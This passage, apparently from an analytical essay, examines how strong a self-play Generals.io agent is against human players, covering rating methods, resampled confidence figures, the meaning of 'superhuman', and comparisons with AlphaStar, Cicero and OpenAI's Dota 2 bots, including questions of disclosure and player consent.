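$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i v_j - u_j v_i)}}.$$

If every $u$ equals 1, the formula depends only on the difference between the $v$ scores and reduces to Elo, with stronger players having lower $v$. With $u$ and $v$ as coordinates, three players spaced evenly around a circle beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo-RCC, described in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead adds learned categories that describe which kinds of player counter which others. In games such as Age of Empires II, it identified the stronger player about as accurately as neural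 networks did.

Nash averaging, also from *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, drops the single scale. It treats evaluation as a game in which two people each choose a player to represent them in a match, without knowing the other's choice. The method finds the mixture of choices that no alternative can beat, and rates every player by the expected result against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture is a third of each. If one player beats everybody else more often than not, the mixture consists of that player alone. Adding a copy of a player doesn't change these ratings, but it does change mElo ratings, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out. This makes Nash averaging useful on a ladder where one person can have several accounts.

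But these methods need more games per player than a ladder usually provides, because with few games their additional numbers mostly fit noise. Tang and colleagues examined records from eight competitions, including 427,000 StarCraft games between 22,000 people. In all eight, the results departed from Elo's one-number model by more than chance could explain. Even so, Elo and its close relatives predicted the next game better than mElo in most of them. In StarCraft, with about 39 games per player, Elo's average log loss (lower is better) was 0.571, compared with 0.583 for mElo and 0.675 for using each pair's past record. Always predicting 50% gives 0.693. mElo did better than Elo for Hearthstone, where the "players" were 27 types of card deck with more than 4,600 games each.

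Cycles can also appear by chance in small samples. *Game Arena* (2026) ranks language models that play the party game Werewolf. Over all 31,472 games, the models fell into a strict order, and Elo agreed with two methods borrowed from voting theory. Random samples of 1,000 of those games contained about two cycles each on average.

The Generals.io data are even sparser than the StarCraft data. During the agent's two months on the ladder, the average player played about 24 ranked games, and fewer than 0.2% of all possible pairs of players can have met. The agent won more than half of its games against every opponent it met at least ten times, so there is no sign of a cycle that includes it. Cycles among its rivals could still affect the size of its lead.

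### Replaying two months of the ladder

The site doesn't publish $\sigma$, so outsiders can't tell how certain the official stars are. Straka and colleagues therefore rated the whole ladder again from its replays. The two-month window contained 173,815 ranked one-against-one games. They dropped eight faulty records and the 31 games between their own two accounts, then ordered the remaining 173,776 by estimated finishing time. They merged accounts only when the owner had confirmed them: two for the agent, two for shimatetsu, three for Mithraaaa and six for I Got Smoke. This left 14,616 identities, though some people are probably still counted more than once.

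Everyone began with the same rating, and the researchers replayed the games with three values of $K$ for Elo and three of $\tau$ for OpenSkill. The agent came first in all six versions:

| Rating | Agent's lead | Chance of an equal or higher rival, whole field | Same, players with 100 or more games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, $K=10$ | 154 points | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Elo, $K=20$ | 137 points | 6% | 3% |
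| Elo, $K=40$ | 156 points | 25% | 11% |
| OpenSkill, $\tau=0$ | 8.8 | – | 2.3% |
| OpenSkill, $\tau=1/12$ | 10.7 | – | 1.2% |
| OpenSkill, $\tau=1/6$ | 13.2 | – | 0.7% |

For Elo, the percentages come from resampling whole days. Each of 20,000 trials drew 62 days at random with replacement from the window's 62 calendar days, so some days appeared several times and others not at all. The trial then replayed Elo on those days' games and compared the agent's rating with the highest rating among the other players. The percentage is the share of trials in which that player's rating equaled or exceeded the agent's. Drawing whole days keeps together games that depend on one another, such as a string of rematches or an evening when someone played badly. Each trial also has to find the highest-rated rival again, because a different person may have had the lucky run each time.

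The 25% at $K=40$ therefore estimates how often this way of calculating ratings would have put somebody level with or ahead of the agent if the days had gone differently. It is not the probability that somebody on the ladder is better than the agent. It doesn't account for errors in Elo's formula, and the researchers chose the window and the analysis after the games had ended.

In five of the six versions, Straka and colleagues conclude with over 95% confidence that the agent was the strongest player. For $K=20$, confidence exceeds 95% only among the 571 players with at least 100 games, and it is 94% against the whole field. In 43% of the $K=20$ trials, the strongest rival was a player with 50 to 100 games who had had a good run, so the 100-game cutoff removes many of the awkward cases. They also report results for the other cutoffs they tried, including those that didn't help the agent.

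### Why K changes the answer

$K$ sets how quickly old games stop affecting a rating. Against an equal opponent with a correct rating, each game removes about 1.4% of the error in a player's rating at $K=10$, and 5.8% at $K=40$. Half the error is gone after about 48 games at $K=10$ and 12 at $K=40$. This is close to Straka and colleagues' rule of thumb that a rating reflects the last $400/K$ games, or 40 and 10 games for these values of $K$.

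Ratings that depend mostly on recent games fluctuate more. By the same arithmetic, the rating of a player of constant skill varies around its correct value with a standard deviation of about 30 points at $K=10$ and 60 points at $K=40$. A player who wins 71% of games on average still wins five or fewer out of ten about 13% of the time. With thousands of people on the ladder, someone is always on a lucky streak, and at $K=40$ that can bring a rival's rating close to the agent's.

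A frozen agent's strength doesn't change, so its old games are as informative as its new ones, which favors a small $K$. But a small $K$ underrates strong players who have played few games. Suppose a player's true strength is 400 points above the starting value, and all their opponents are equally strong and correctly rated. After 100 games, the player's rating is still about 115 points too low at $K=10$, but only about 2 points too low at $K=40$. The agent played 1,147 games in the window, and nobody else in the top ten played more than 403, so some of its 154-point lead at $K=10$ probably comes from playing more. But the lead was just as large at $K=40$, where this advantage almost disappears, so the agent's first place doesn't depend on it.

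FIDE uses a K-factor of 40 for newcomers until they have played 30 games, 20 for most other players and 10 for those who have reached 2,400, so its practice doesn't give a single value to use. Most players on Generals.io are closer in experience to FIDE's newcomers than to its masters, since only 2,229 of the agent's 14,613 rivals had 20 or more games in the window.

OpenSkill avoids part of the dilemma by changing newcomers' ratings in large steps and regulars' ratings in small ones. Its results are therefore better evidence than those of any single version of Elo, but they aren't independent of the $K=10$ result. Under the update rule given earlier, a regular player's $\sigma$ settles at about 2.9 when $\tau=1/6$, and each game then removes about 1.4% of the error in the player's rating, as at $K=10$. With the two smaller values of $\tau$, each game removes even less.

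### How much does a rival's absence matter?

The OpenSkill percentages come from the bell curves themselves. Take the agent A and one rival $h$. Let $d = \mu_A-\mu_h$ be the gap between their means and $w$ their combined uncertainty, with $w^2 = \sigma_A^2+\sigma_h^2$. The chance that the agent is the stronger player is

$$P(A > h) = \Phi(d/w),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the agent's mean is 8.8 higher and both uncertainties are 3, this is about 98%. A similar calculation covers all the rivals at once.

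In the basic version, $\sigma$, the uncertainty about a player's skill, does not grow while the player is away. Straka and colleagues also tested a rule under which $\sigma$ grows by a third of a point for every day of absence after the second, which takes off one star a day, as the site does. This rule brought the recomputed stars somewhat closer to the official ones in season 44, with a typical error of 1.36 instead of 1.69. But it is a guess, because the developers have described only the effect of decay on stars, not how the server produces it.

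With this rule, the agent still had the highest rating, but the probability that it was stronger than all 571 regular players fell from 97.7–99.3% to 65.4–72.2%. The probability that it was stronger than the whole field fell much further, because the field includes a great many absent players and each has a small chance of being the best. Someone with a $\sigma$ of 3 who stays away for 40 days ends up with a $\sigma$ of 15.7, which makes their rating almost as uncertain as a complete beginner's.

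Six weeks away surely doesn't invalidate the evidence from a hundred games, so this decay rule overstates the uncertainty about a player's skill. Decay rules give people a reason to keep playing, which is a different aim from estimating their skill. But leaving $\sigma$ unchanged during an absence understates the uncertainty, since people do improve or get rusty. The probability that the agent was the strongest player probably lies between the two sets of figures. More games against the returning players would narrow it down faster than a better formula.

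### The top 0.003% of what?

A percentile avoids the question of scale, since it needs only a rank and a number of players. But somebody has to decide whom to count. Straka and Schmid wrote that their 2025 agent, after 4,700 games against people, consistently ranked in the top 0.003% of the one-against-one leaderboard, among the top 25 players. For 25th place to be the top 0.003%, the leaderboard must have had

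$$\frac{25}{0.00003} \approx 830{,}000$$

entries. Only several thousand people play Generals.io in a week, so nearly all of those entries must be old or abandoned accounts. In a 2026 conference abstract about the newer agent, Straka and colleagues describe the leaderboard as having over 5,000 players. Against that number, 25th place is the top 0.5%, a figure more than 160 times as large for the same rank.

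The percentile changes with other reasonable choices of which players to count. Finishing 25th would be in the top 0.17% of the 14,616 identities that played a ranked game in the 2026 window, but only in the top 4.4% of the 571 regulars. The choice can also reverse a comparison between games. AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating put it in the top 0.2% of ranked StarCraft players in Europe. The 2025 Generals.io agent looks far more exceptional than AlphaStar if the 830,000 accounts count, but less so if only the 5,000 players do.

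## How well have the agents done against people, and does that justify the word superhuman?

An agent can rank highly and still lose most of its games against the best players. The 2025 agent, zero v3, placed among the top 25 after 4,700 games against people, but won only about 10% of its games against the top five, a deficit of roughly 380 Elo points. Straka and Schmid themselves take this as a sign that the agent could still improve a good deal.

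Its advantage over older bots was slim too. It won 54.8% of its games against Human.exe, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 59.0%, so the true rate might be barely above half. Bots may also enter Generals.io's quarterly championships, but none had earned a top placing by 2025.

### The 2026 record

In its two months on the ladder, the 2026 agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won 69 of the 78 games against other bots and 877 of the 1,069 against people. Straka and colleagues sorted the games against people by the number of stars the opponent had at the time:

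| Opponent's stars | Games | Won | Lost | Win rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 110 | 48 | 69.6% | 63% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 263 | 67 | 79.7% | 75% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 198 | 37 | 84.3% | 79% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 306 | 40 | 88.4% | 85% |
| All people | 1,069 | 877 | 192 | 82.0% | 79% |

The lower bound is the smallest true win rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, assuming the games are independent. It is above 50% in every row.

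The two most important opponents are Mithraaaa, whom many players consider the best of all time, and shimatetsu, who reached almost the same top rating during the window. Straka and colleagues counted the games on all the accounts that either player had confirmed, plus 15 games that the same checkpoint played after the window, up to 20 September. The agent's record is 189–67 (73.8%) against Mithraaaa and 32–18 (64.0%) against shimatetsu.

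It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, and 22 of 23 unrated games against zero v3. Two rough estimates of the progress since 2025 agree surprisingly well. Zero v3 trailed the top five by about 380 Elo points, and the new agent leads people with 100 or more stars by about 145, so it has gained about 525 points if the two groups are equally strong. The 22–1 result against zero v3 corresponds to a lead of about 537 points. This second estimate is very uncertain because, with only 23 games played, the true win rate could still be 80%, which would mean a lead of only about 240.

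### How strong would an equal opponent be?

Nobody with a long record against the agent won half of the games. Straka and colleagues therefore estimated how many stars such a player would need. They fitted a logistic regression, a curve that ties the agent's chance of winning, $p$, to the opponent's stars, $r$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,(r^*-r).$$

Here $r^*$ is the break-even rating, at which $p$ is one half, and $b$ sets how fast the agent's chances fall as opponents get stronger. The fitted $r^*$ is 132 stars, with a 95% interval from 120 to 151, and the agent has a 68% chance against an opponent with 109 stars. Together these imply that $b$ is about 0.033, so the agent's odds fall by 28% for every ten stars added to the opponent's rating.

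The estimate of 132 is an extrapolation 23 stars past the data, because no one who played the agent at least ten times had more than 109 stars in any of those games. When Straka and colleagues fitted the curve only to the 488 games against people with at least 90 stars, the break-even rating was 123, with an interval from 108 to 217. The lower end, 108, is a rating shimatetsu has had.

The fitted slope is also suspiciously flat. With the OpenSkill settings that Straka and colleagues used to recompute the ladder, a ten-star difference between two regular players should change the odds of winning by a factor of about 2.2, but in the agent's games the factor is only 1.4. An agent with 118 stars should beat people with 75 stars about 97% of the time, yet it won 88.4% of its games against everyone below 80 stars.

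Part of the reason is probably that stars are a poor measure of some people's skill. I Got Smoke never had more than 82 stars in a game against the agent and still won four out of ten, and the account had 99 late in the window. Errors of this kind flatten the curve, so it crosses 50% further out. Dropped connections would do the same, because they make the agent lose games regardless of the opponent. The real break-even rating is therefore more likely to be below 132 than above it.

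### One opponent, 249 games

Mithraaaa played 249 of the 1,069 games against people, nearly a quarter. Without those games the agent's win rate is

$$\frac{877-184}{1{,}069-249} = \frac{693}{820} \approx 84.5\%,$$

so this one player's persistence pulled the headline figure down. The effect could go the other way among the strongest opponents. Suppose 100 of the 158 games in the top row of the table were Mithraaaa's and the agent won them at its overall rate against that player, 73.9%. It would then have won about 62% of the other 58, which is much less comfortable. The released replay files include each player's stars, so anybody can work out the exact split.

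The agent played 21 people at least ten times each. Its average win rate against them, counting each person equally, is 80%. Its other opponents played only a few games each and together won 30 of 333.

Repeated games also affect the margin of error. Straka and colleagues give ±2.2 points for the overall win rate, which assumes that each game is a fresh draw. But 249 games against Mithraaaa reveal a lot about one person and little about how the agent would do against the next stranger. A common remedy is to treat each opponent as a single observation. If opponent $i$ played $n_i$ games and the agent won $w_i$ of them, and the agent's win rate over all $N$ games is $p$, the standard error becomes

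$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i - p\,n_i)^2}.$$

For the 21 regular opponents, the sum is about 600, and Mithraaaa accounts for 411 of it. This makes the standard error 2.3 points instead of 1.2, and the margin around 82.0% about ±4.5 points. The formula is unreliable when one opponent dominates the sum, but no plausible correction would bring the overall rate near 50%.

The record against Mithraaaa also holds up when discounted in the same way. Rematches in one evening resemble each other, since a player who is tired in one game is still tired in the next. Even if only one game in eight counts as new evidence, that leaves about 24 wins in 32 games, and a fair coin would come up heads that often less than 1% of the time.

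The evidence that the agent is better than shimatetsu is weaker. Straka and colleagues report that an evenly matched player would have a 3.2% chance of doing at least as well as 32–18. If only every second game counted, the chance would be about 11%. Because they tested two opponents, the usual correction requires 2.5% or less.

### Choices made after the games

The researchers' confidence figures leave out the effect of choosing the window and the analysis afterwards.

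The choice of window probably did little to distort the overall ladder result. The window starts on the second account's first day, a natural starting point, and ends exactly two months later. The agent led every weekly table in that period, so moving either end by a week or two would not have changed the result much.

The added games did matter for shimatetsu. Inside the window the agent's record was 25–17, and if the two were evenly matched, it would do at least that well about 14% of the time. Straka and colleagues added eight games from September, which the agent won 7–1, and these brought that probability below the usual 5% threshold. Six of the eight took place on the last day they counted. The agent is probably the better player, but saying so with confidence would take about fifty more games, with the stopping point fixed in advance.

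The opponents were also self-selected, since people who dislike losing to a program can stop queueing or decline a rematch. This could bias the agent's win rate in either direction. The rate understates the agent's strength if players who lose leave and those who do well against it stay, and overstates it if the strongest players stay away to protect their rank.

At least one such gap is visible. The account d3st1ny, the agent's closest rival in the final week, played it fewer than ten times, as did zZz, the closest rival two weeks earlier. Either may be a second account of someone the agent often played, because the researchers merged accounts only when an owner had confirmed them.

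Straka and colleagues also left out 44 unrated custom games from the same period. This is sensible, since people try odd things when nothing is at stake, but it means the record covers only rated games.

### What does superhuman mean here?

Ranking first on a ladder isn't enough to make a player superhuman, because somebody always ranks first and it is usually a person. In their conference abstract, Straka and colleagues supported the word mainly with the agent's first place on a leaderboard of over 5,000 players. Under the stricter definition in the October version of the paper, the agent had to lead the official standings, come first under every recomputed rating, win more than half its games against every rating band, and be significantly ahead of each of the two strongest people.

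The size of the lead matters too. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* compares the agent, at 118 stars, with the strongest active person, at 101. Those 17 stars are as large as the gap between that person and the player in 25th place. The agent's margin over the top person was, in other words, as big as the spread among the top 25 people. (Stars also reward playing a lot, which the agent did.)

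If "superhuman" means getting better average results than any person on the ladder, the evidence supports it well. The agent won 82% of its games against people, had the highest recomputed rating under all six settings, and beat the most highly regarded player in almost three-quarters of their games.

A stricter sense of "superhuman" would require the agent to be better than each top player individually. It is clearly better than Mithraaaa and probably better than shimatetsu, but it has played too few games against the others to tell. It beat KyIe VaIentine, who had reached 100 stars, only 12–9, and if the two were equally strong, the agent would do at least that well a third of the time. It played only a few games against d3st1ny and zZz.

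Never losing would be an even stricter standard, but it is a bad one for Generals.io, because fog and simultaneous moves force even a perfect player to guess, and some guesses will be wrong. The agent lost to people 192 times, including 40 losses to opponents with fewer than 80 stars.

For a game like this, the theoretical ideal is to be unexploitable. The exploitability of a fixed policy $\pi$ is what the best possible opponent could win against it on average:

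$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \pi' \text{ plays against } \pi\right],$$

where $R$ is +1 if the opponent wins and −1 if the opponent loses. The one-against-one game treats both players alike, so at least one policy has an exploitability of zero, and it wins half its games or more on average against anybody. The walkthrough notes that exact methods for finding such a policy can't cope with a game the size of Generals.io. An opponent who could win 60% of the time against the agent would show that its exploitability is at least 0.2. Nobody on the ladder did this over ten games or more, but that is a fact about the people who tried, most of whom played a handful of games and were not looking for a hole.

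The walkthrough also gives a theoretical reason for optimism. Magnetic mirror descent, a training method that keeps each new policy close to the previous one, provably converges to a kind of equilibrium in two-player games with hidden information. Straka argues that PPO's limit on the size of each update does nearly the same job, so ordinary self-play should approach an equilibrium too. This explains why the simple recipe might work, but it doesn't measure how exploitable the finished 15-million-parameter network is, since that network was trained with a different algorithm and stopped after seven days.

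Researchers have also called agents for other games superhuman, on rather different evidence. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, describe their agent for Stratego, a board wargame with hidden pieces, as playing at a "vastly superhuman level". According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), it beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws. Counting draws as half a point, that is a score of 85%, or a lead of about 300 Elo points. The Generals.io agent's leads over Mithraaaa and shimatetsu are about 180 and 100 points. However, the Stratego result comes from 20 games against one champion, while the Generals.io agent had its smaller edge over a much larger and more varied set of people. DeepMind's team had more cautiously claimed only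 Grandmaster level for AlphaStar.

Generals.io also has fewer human players to compare against. StarCraft II has full-time professionals and had about 90,000 ranked players on one server when AlphaStar played there, while the Generals.io agent had only 571 rivals who played regularly. Beating the best of a few hundred regulars is easier than beating the best professionals, and a larger community might well include someone who could match the agent.

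"Superhuman" fairly describes the agent's results on the ladder, as long as the word doesn't imply that good players have no chance. On the latest figures, shimatetsu wins more than one in three games against the agent.

### Second place

By August 2026, the agent had fallen to second on the ladder, according to the walkthrough. Straka doesn't name the account in first place, but writes that other people were building on the published simulator and agent, and that some of them were "arguably ahead".

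The best clue to the new leader is Arnold's remark in early September that the bot ranked first on Generals.io had the same maker as the top entry in the bot contest. Arnold names neither the bot nor its maker. The bot is unlikely to have been Average Joe, because Schmid's employer, EquiLibre Technologies, co-hosted the contest. Most likely another program had overtaken Average Joe, perhaps one that started from Average Joe's published code.

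Inactivity may have contributed to the agent's fall in rank. During the window it played 291 rated games against Mithraaaa and shimatetsu. In the next fifteen weeks it played them only 15 times, so it may have been online much less. Under the decay rule in the site's *Version History*, an account loses about 19 stars over three idle weeks, and the agent led the next account by 16.8 stars at the end of the window. It could therefore have lost first place without losing a game, so the fall in rank is weak evidence that anybody had learned to beat it.

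Repeated losses to its old human rivals would weaken the claim that the agent plays better than people do, but the existence of a stronger bot doesn't. In September, the unchanged checkpoint won ten of twelve rated games against its old rivals Mithraaaa and shimatetsu.

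## What changes when people know the opponent is a machine and can play it again?

By September 2026, Mithraaaa had played the 2026 agent more than 250 times and knew that it was a program, whereas AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net were not meant to know they were playing one. Testers who hide an agent's identity learn how it does against people's ordinary play, but if they reveal it, the results can also depend on whether people study the agent, look for its weak spots or quit when they see its name.

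### Keeping the secret

Blizzard asked players for permission before AlphaStar joined the European StarCraft II ladder in 2019. According to Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, players opted in through a pop-up window and could change their answer at any time. Blizzard did not tell them which of their matches were against AlphaStar, or when and how often it played. A win or loss against it changed a player's rating as usual. DeepMind would use the replays for research, but AlphaStar would not train on them.

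DeepMind hid which opponents were AlphaStar because it wanted to see the agent play against people's usual mix of strategies. Someone who knows the opponent is a program may try an odd early attack that they would never risk against a person. The secrecy also meant that players could refuse the whole test but not a particular match.

An agent playing in secret can also be identified, as AlphaStar's midpoint accounts were. After that, some opponents know they are playing a machine and others don't, and nobody can reliably tell later which games belong to which group.

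In 2022 researchers at Meta ran a hidden test with less explicit consent. Their agent, Cicero, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October. The site told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI players. Nobody told the 82 people who met Cicero that it was in their games, and players could not see one another's user names.

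Cicero sent 5,277 messages and took an average of 25.8% of the points per game, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. No message during the games suggested that anyone thought they were talking to a machine. One player mentioned after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the others did not pursue this. Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this went unnoticed because players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, and people in a hurry make similar mistakes.

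Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, give two reasons for not telling the players that Cicero was a machine. The researchers wanted to know whether it could pass as a person, and they expected people to treat a known machine differently. They had some evidence for this from an earlier experiment with a version of Diplomacy that has no messages, in which several players said they had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it.

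That is a good reason in Diplomacy, where six players who agree to attack the seventh will usually destroy it, however well it plays. It is a weaker reason in a one-against-one game, because the opponent is already trying to win, and knowing that the other side is a program only changes how they play.

### The 2017 Dota 2 bot

OpenAI took the opposite approach with Dota 2. The full game is five against five, but OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced a bot that had beaten top professionals at the one-against-one version under standard tournament rules. On 11 August 2017 it beat the former world champion Dendi on the main stage of The International, the game's biggest championship, where everyone knew a bot was playing.

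The bot changed during the week of the event, so its results come from several versions. On Monday, the professional Pajkatt lost two games to it but won one after buying a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. OpenAI then added this purchase to those used against the bot in training. Two days later, a newer version beat Arteezy 10–0. The next version, after more training, beat Sumail, the top one-against-one player, 6–0.

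Sumail lost six games to the agent and called it unbeatable, then won two of three games against the previous day's version. The extra day of training may have made the newer version stronger, or Sumail may have learned from the six losses. Three games are too few to tell. A longer series would not have separated these explanations either if both sides had kept improving.

People learned from the bot in other ways. In May, a tester of modest skill said they were improving faster than the bot was. A semi-professional tester later surprised Arteezy with a strategy learned from the bot.

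OpenAI also set the bot up at The International and let visitors try to beat it by any means they liked. They played over 1,000 games, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three approaches that worked:

- A player could repeatedly lure away the creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march toward the enemy, just as they appeared. Dozens of them ended up chasing the player around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
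- Two cheap items made a player faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, after which the player needed only one more.
- Several strong players killed the bot at the lowest level by landing three to five damaging spells in a short time, which takes a lot of skill.

Creep luring is the most informative of the three, because nobody would win an ordinary match that way. It is the kind of idea people have when they know they are facing a program and have plenty of attempts. The visitors also played far more games than the professionals, so the thousand attempts may have mattered as much as knowing the opponent was a program.

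### OpenAI Five against the internet

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five, the agent for the five-against-five game, beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for a long weekend. The company said it had known that the earlier bot was exploitable and wanted the community's help in finding out whether this one was too (OpenAI, 2019). Anyone could register, and the results went to a public leaderboard.

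The rules were more restrictive than in normal Dota 2. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, the characters that players choose from, and the organisers removed items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 ms on average, slightly faster than the 250 ms or so that people typically need to respond to something they see.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams between 18 and 21 April and won 99.4% of them. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some right after choosing heroes. Excluding those games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0% (4,075 wins and 42 losses).

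People also quit early when they play each other. In the 10,000 ranked Generals.io games that Straka and colleagues replayed to check their simulator, 38% ended with a resignation, and most of those games were between people. About 43% of OpenAI Five's games ended when its opponents left. The two games have different customs about giving up, but the comparison doesn't suggest that people were unusually quick to concede to a program.

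Twenty-nine teams won at least one game. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came in game 459, just over six hours after the start. If the bot's chance of losing had been constant all weekend, it would have had about a 7% chance of winning its first 458 games (assuming GamesBeat counted only competitive games). The late first win is therefore weak evidence that people were learning.

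One team won ten games, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) also notes. That cannot be luck. At the average rate of one loss in 173 games, a team would have needed well over a thousand games to collect ten wins, and the event lasted about 78 hours. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so nearly all of them won just once. (Engadget's count of three more teams with three straight wins doesn't quite fit these totals.)

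The winning teams also seem to have played more. According to GamesBeat, teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. If that figure pools all their games, they played about 175 in total, or six per team, while the average team played 2.3. Practice may have made them better, or playing more may have given them more chances to win. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing the order of each team's games.

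The average team played OpenAI Five so few times that the system's 99.4% win rate comes mostly from games against teams with little experience against it. The record of the team that won ten games is a better guide to how OpenAI Five would have done against opponents with time to learn.

### An open secret on Generals.io

*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports that shimatetsu, like Mithraaaa, knew the Generals.io agent was a program. Straka and colleagues don't say how many of the other opponents knew.

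Most people could not have recognized the accounts as bots by their names. Average Joe could be a person's username, and L_7d_gae90_30k_ema is the name of a training run, which a machine-learning researcher would understand much better than a casual player. Corsair Coalition, whose software connects bots to the game, cites developer documentation that requires a bot's name to start with "[Bot]". Neither account had the tag, and neither does Human.exe. The rule may apply only to the separate bot server, or the site may not enforce it.

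The same network happened to play under one name that looks human and one that doesn't. Comparing the two accounts' first games against each opponent would give an estimate of how a machine-like name affects people's play, though only a crude one, because regulars already knew Average Joe from earlier agents and the matchmaker doesn't assign opponents at random.

None of the tests in this section ran the same agent with and without disclosing that it was a machine, so nobody can say how much disclosure changes an agent's win rate. Testing this would be simple on a game with this much traffic. The same frozen agent could play on two accounts, only one of them labeled as a machine, against opponents who had agreed to take part.

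### Measuring an opponent that doesn't learn

Someone who meets a frozen agent for the hundredth time has had 99 games to learn from, while the agent has learned nothing. Let $n_k$ be the number of games that were somebody's $k$-th meeting with the agent and $p_k$ the agent's win rate in those games. The overall win rate is

$$\bar p = \frac{\sum_k n_k\,p_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

If people learn to beat the agent, its win rate against them falls as they play it again, and its average win rate depends on how many of them come back. The same agent would have a higher average against a thousand people who each play it once than against ten who play it repeatedly. It therefore makes sense to report the win rate over time and by how many times the player has already faced the agent.

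The 2026 agent's games against people include a lot of later meetings:

| Meeting with the same person | Games | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 543 | All |
| 11th to 50th | 247 | 17 |
| 51st or later | 279 | 2 |

Based on the totals that Straka and colleagues give for each opponent, more than a quarter of the agent's games against people were against Mithraaaa or Kongbai after that player had faced it fifty times.

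The agent won 91% of its games against people it met fewer than ten times and 78% against the 21 people it met more often. This gap alone doesn't show that people learned, because the matchmaker repeatedly gives a top-rated agent strong opponents and only occasionally weak ones, so the regulars were better players to begin with. Selection can also push the other way if people who can't find a way to beat the agent leave.

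The remedy is to compare each person with themselves. One could fit

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_i - \beta\ln(1+m),$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's starting advantage over opponent $i$ and $m$ is the number of times they have met before. A positive $\beta$ means that people improve with experience. With $\beta = 0.2$, an agent that wins 80% of its first meetings with some player would win only 61% of the time by the hundredth.

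Straka and colleagues report totals for each opponent but don't break them down by earlier meetings. Anybody could do this with the released replays, whose start times and account names are enough to put each pair's games in order.

However, the data could detect only large effects. If someone compared the first half of Mithraaaa's 249 games with the second, the difference in the agent's win rate would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, given that the agent won about 74% of the games. The win rate would have to fall by around 15 points for the comparison to be likely to detect it. The same comparison would be a little less sensitive for Kongbai's 130 games. Nobody else played more than 42 games, so any learning curve beyond that point would be based on only two people.

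The agent won 12 of its 15 later games against Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, with no sign of a collapse. But most of those games came in September, after months in which the two players had hardly faced it, and they may have been out of practice.

Counting from 8 April also misses earlier experience. Straka and Schmid had already run their 2025 agent under the name Average Joe, and other development versions later used the same account. A regular player might have played many games against similar agents before first meeting the new one. The site keeps replays of those games too, so an analyst could count them separately.

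Watching replays is harder to count. A player can study the agent for an evening without playing it, and friends can pass on what they find. GamesBeat quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI saying that Dota players teamed up to catalogue OpenAI Five's weaknesses. If that happens, even people playing the agent for the first time do better as the weeks pass. Plotting the results of first meetings by date would show this improvement, but counting how often each player has met the agent would not.

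Someone who plays 249 games against a very strong agent should become better at the game in general, as well as at beating that agent. Adding the player's current stars to the regression would control for general improvement and leave mostly the effect of tricks that work on this agent. A cleaner test would be to swap in another agent of equal strength without notice. If the regulars lost their gains, they had learned how to beat the old agent in particular. Straka and colleagues already have agents that might suit this test, since three of their large training runs with different schedules reached about the same strength.

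### Who agreed to this?

The tests differ in what people had agreed to. OpenAI Five's opponents signed up to play it, and AlphaStar's had opted in beforehand. Cicero's opponents found out they had played a machine when the research was over, and Brown and colleagues then asked for their consent to publish their conversations. Straka and colleagues don't describe asking anyone for consent, and their release names the accounts it includes.

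The case for asking players' consent is weaker on Generals.io than on webDiplomacy, because its games record moves but no private negotiation, and replays are public anyway. Still, people who joined the queue expecting a person were test subjects for some minutes, and those who recognised the account could avoid the game only by leaving and taking a loss. An opt-in button like Blizzard's would have solved this, but it would also have shrunk the pool of opponents, perhaps too much for a game with a few hundred regular players.

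The chess site Lichess has much stricter rules for programs. They must use special bot accounts, which can play rated games by challenge but can't enter tournaments, join the ordinary matchmaking pools or appear on leaderboards. Lichess argues that competitive bot play would come down to who has the most powerful computer. Under these rules, the Generals.io agent could have played only people who chose to play it, and it could not have ranked first.

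Lichess also has a practical reason for the special accounts. About half of its defences against cheating run in the player's client, and a program that connects directly to the server bypasses them. From the server's side, an unlabelled research agent looks much like a cheat. Generals.io shares this concern to some extent, since it has automatically detected players with modified clients and made them surrender since January 2021, according to *Version History*.

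Games against bots on Lichess change a person's rating by only half the usual points. Lichess once tried to rate its built-in computer opponents from games that didn't affect people's own ratings, but it didn't work because people didn't play seriously. This is a good argument for rated tests, including on Generals.io.

The agent lowered other players' ratings only slightly. In Straka and colleagues' recalculation with $K=10$, it gained about 500 Elo points, so its opponents lost about 500 in total, or about three per account. People were probably bothered more by the agent's first place, which left the best human player on the site listed second for ten weeks.

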